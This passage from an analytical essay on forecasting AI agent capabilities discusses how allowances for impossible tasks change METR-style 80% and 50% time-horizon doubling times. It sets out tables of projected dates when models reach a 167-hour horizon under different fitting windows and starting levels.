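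Naam's adjustments matter most for his claim about pace. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and says this hardly affects his overall conclusions. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The next table applies different allowances to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using the same curve as before.

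| Share of requests that no agent could complete | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time, 80% horizon | Doubling time, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

The 80% horizon grows very slowly with no allowance, as Naam says, but doubles every six months with an allowance of 20%. The 50% horizon grows quickly in every case. The 80% point lies far below both groups of tasks, so these results only show how much its growth depends on the allowance. Success rates on short tasks would be better evidence. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show the pace of change.

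Naam is therefore right that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can reliably do alone inside an AI company. The evidence that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks is weak, because it comes from one company over a few months and the difference mostly disappears at the 50% threshold. Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude rose faster than any benchmark trend, though leading a task under supervision is an easier standard than completing it alone.

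### What a forecaster should report

A forecast should give the date for several windows and more than one starting level. The next table shows when models would reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks, starting from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, and correcting for the shape of the curve and errors in task lengths lowers it to about 8.

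| Models fitted | Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | June 2028 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date by more than a year, while the starting level moves it by two to four months. Kwa's note gives a date of 2030 based on the original long-run trend, which started lower and rose more slowly.

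Forecasters should also allow for artefacts in the slope. If the newest horizon is 1.5 times too high and the error built up over the two years since early 2024, the doubling time rises from 89 days to 96, which delays the forecast date by another month. If the error arose in six months and the analyst fitted only those months, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to 124. Forecasters should state the size of their allowance and the period over which they assume the error grew.

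Other measures can show whether the result depends on METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026), compared with 14 in Epoch AI's data. By Naam's rule, the 80% horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's. Because both indices combine similar benchmarks, a forecaster should add at least one measure of real work and say how it differs from the tests. The 50% horizons at OpenAI suggest that real tasks are five times as hard to complete as METR's tasks of the same length. If so, every date in the table moves ten months later, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

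Forecasters should allow for unknown errors by widening the range in both directions. When an earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, Lifland moved his median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he still thought the later date was more accurate. But by November he expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.
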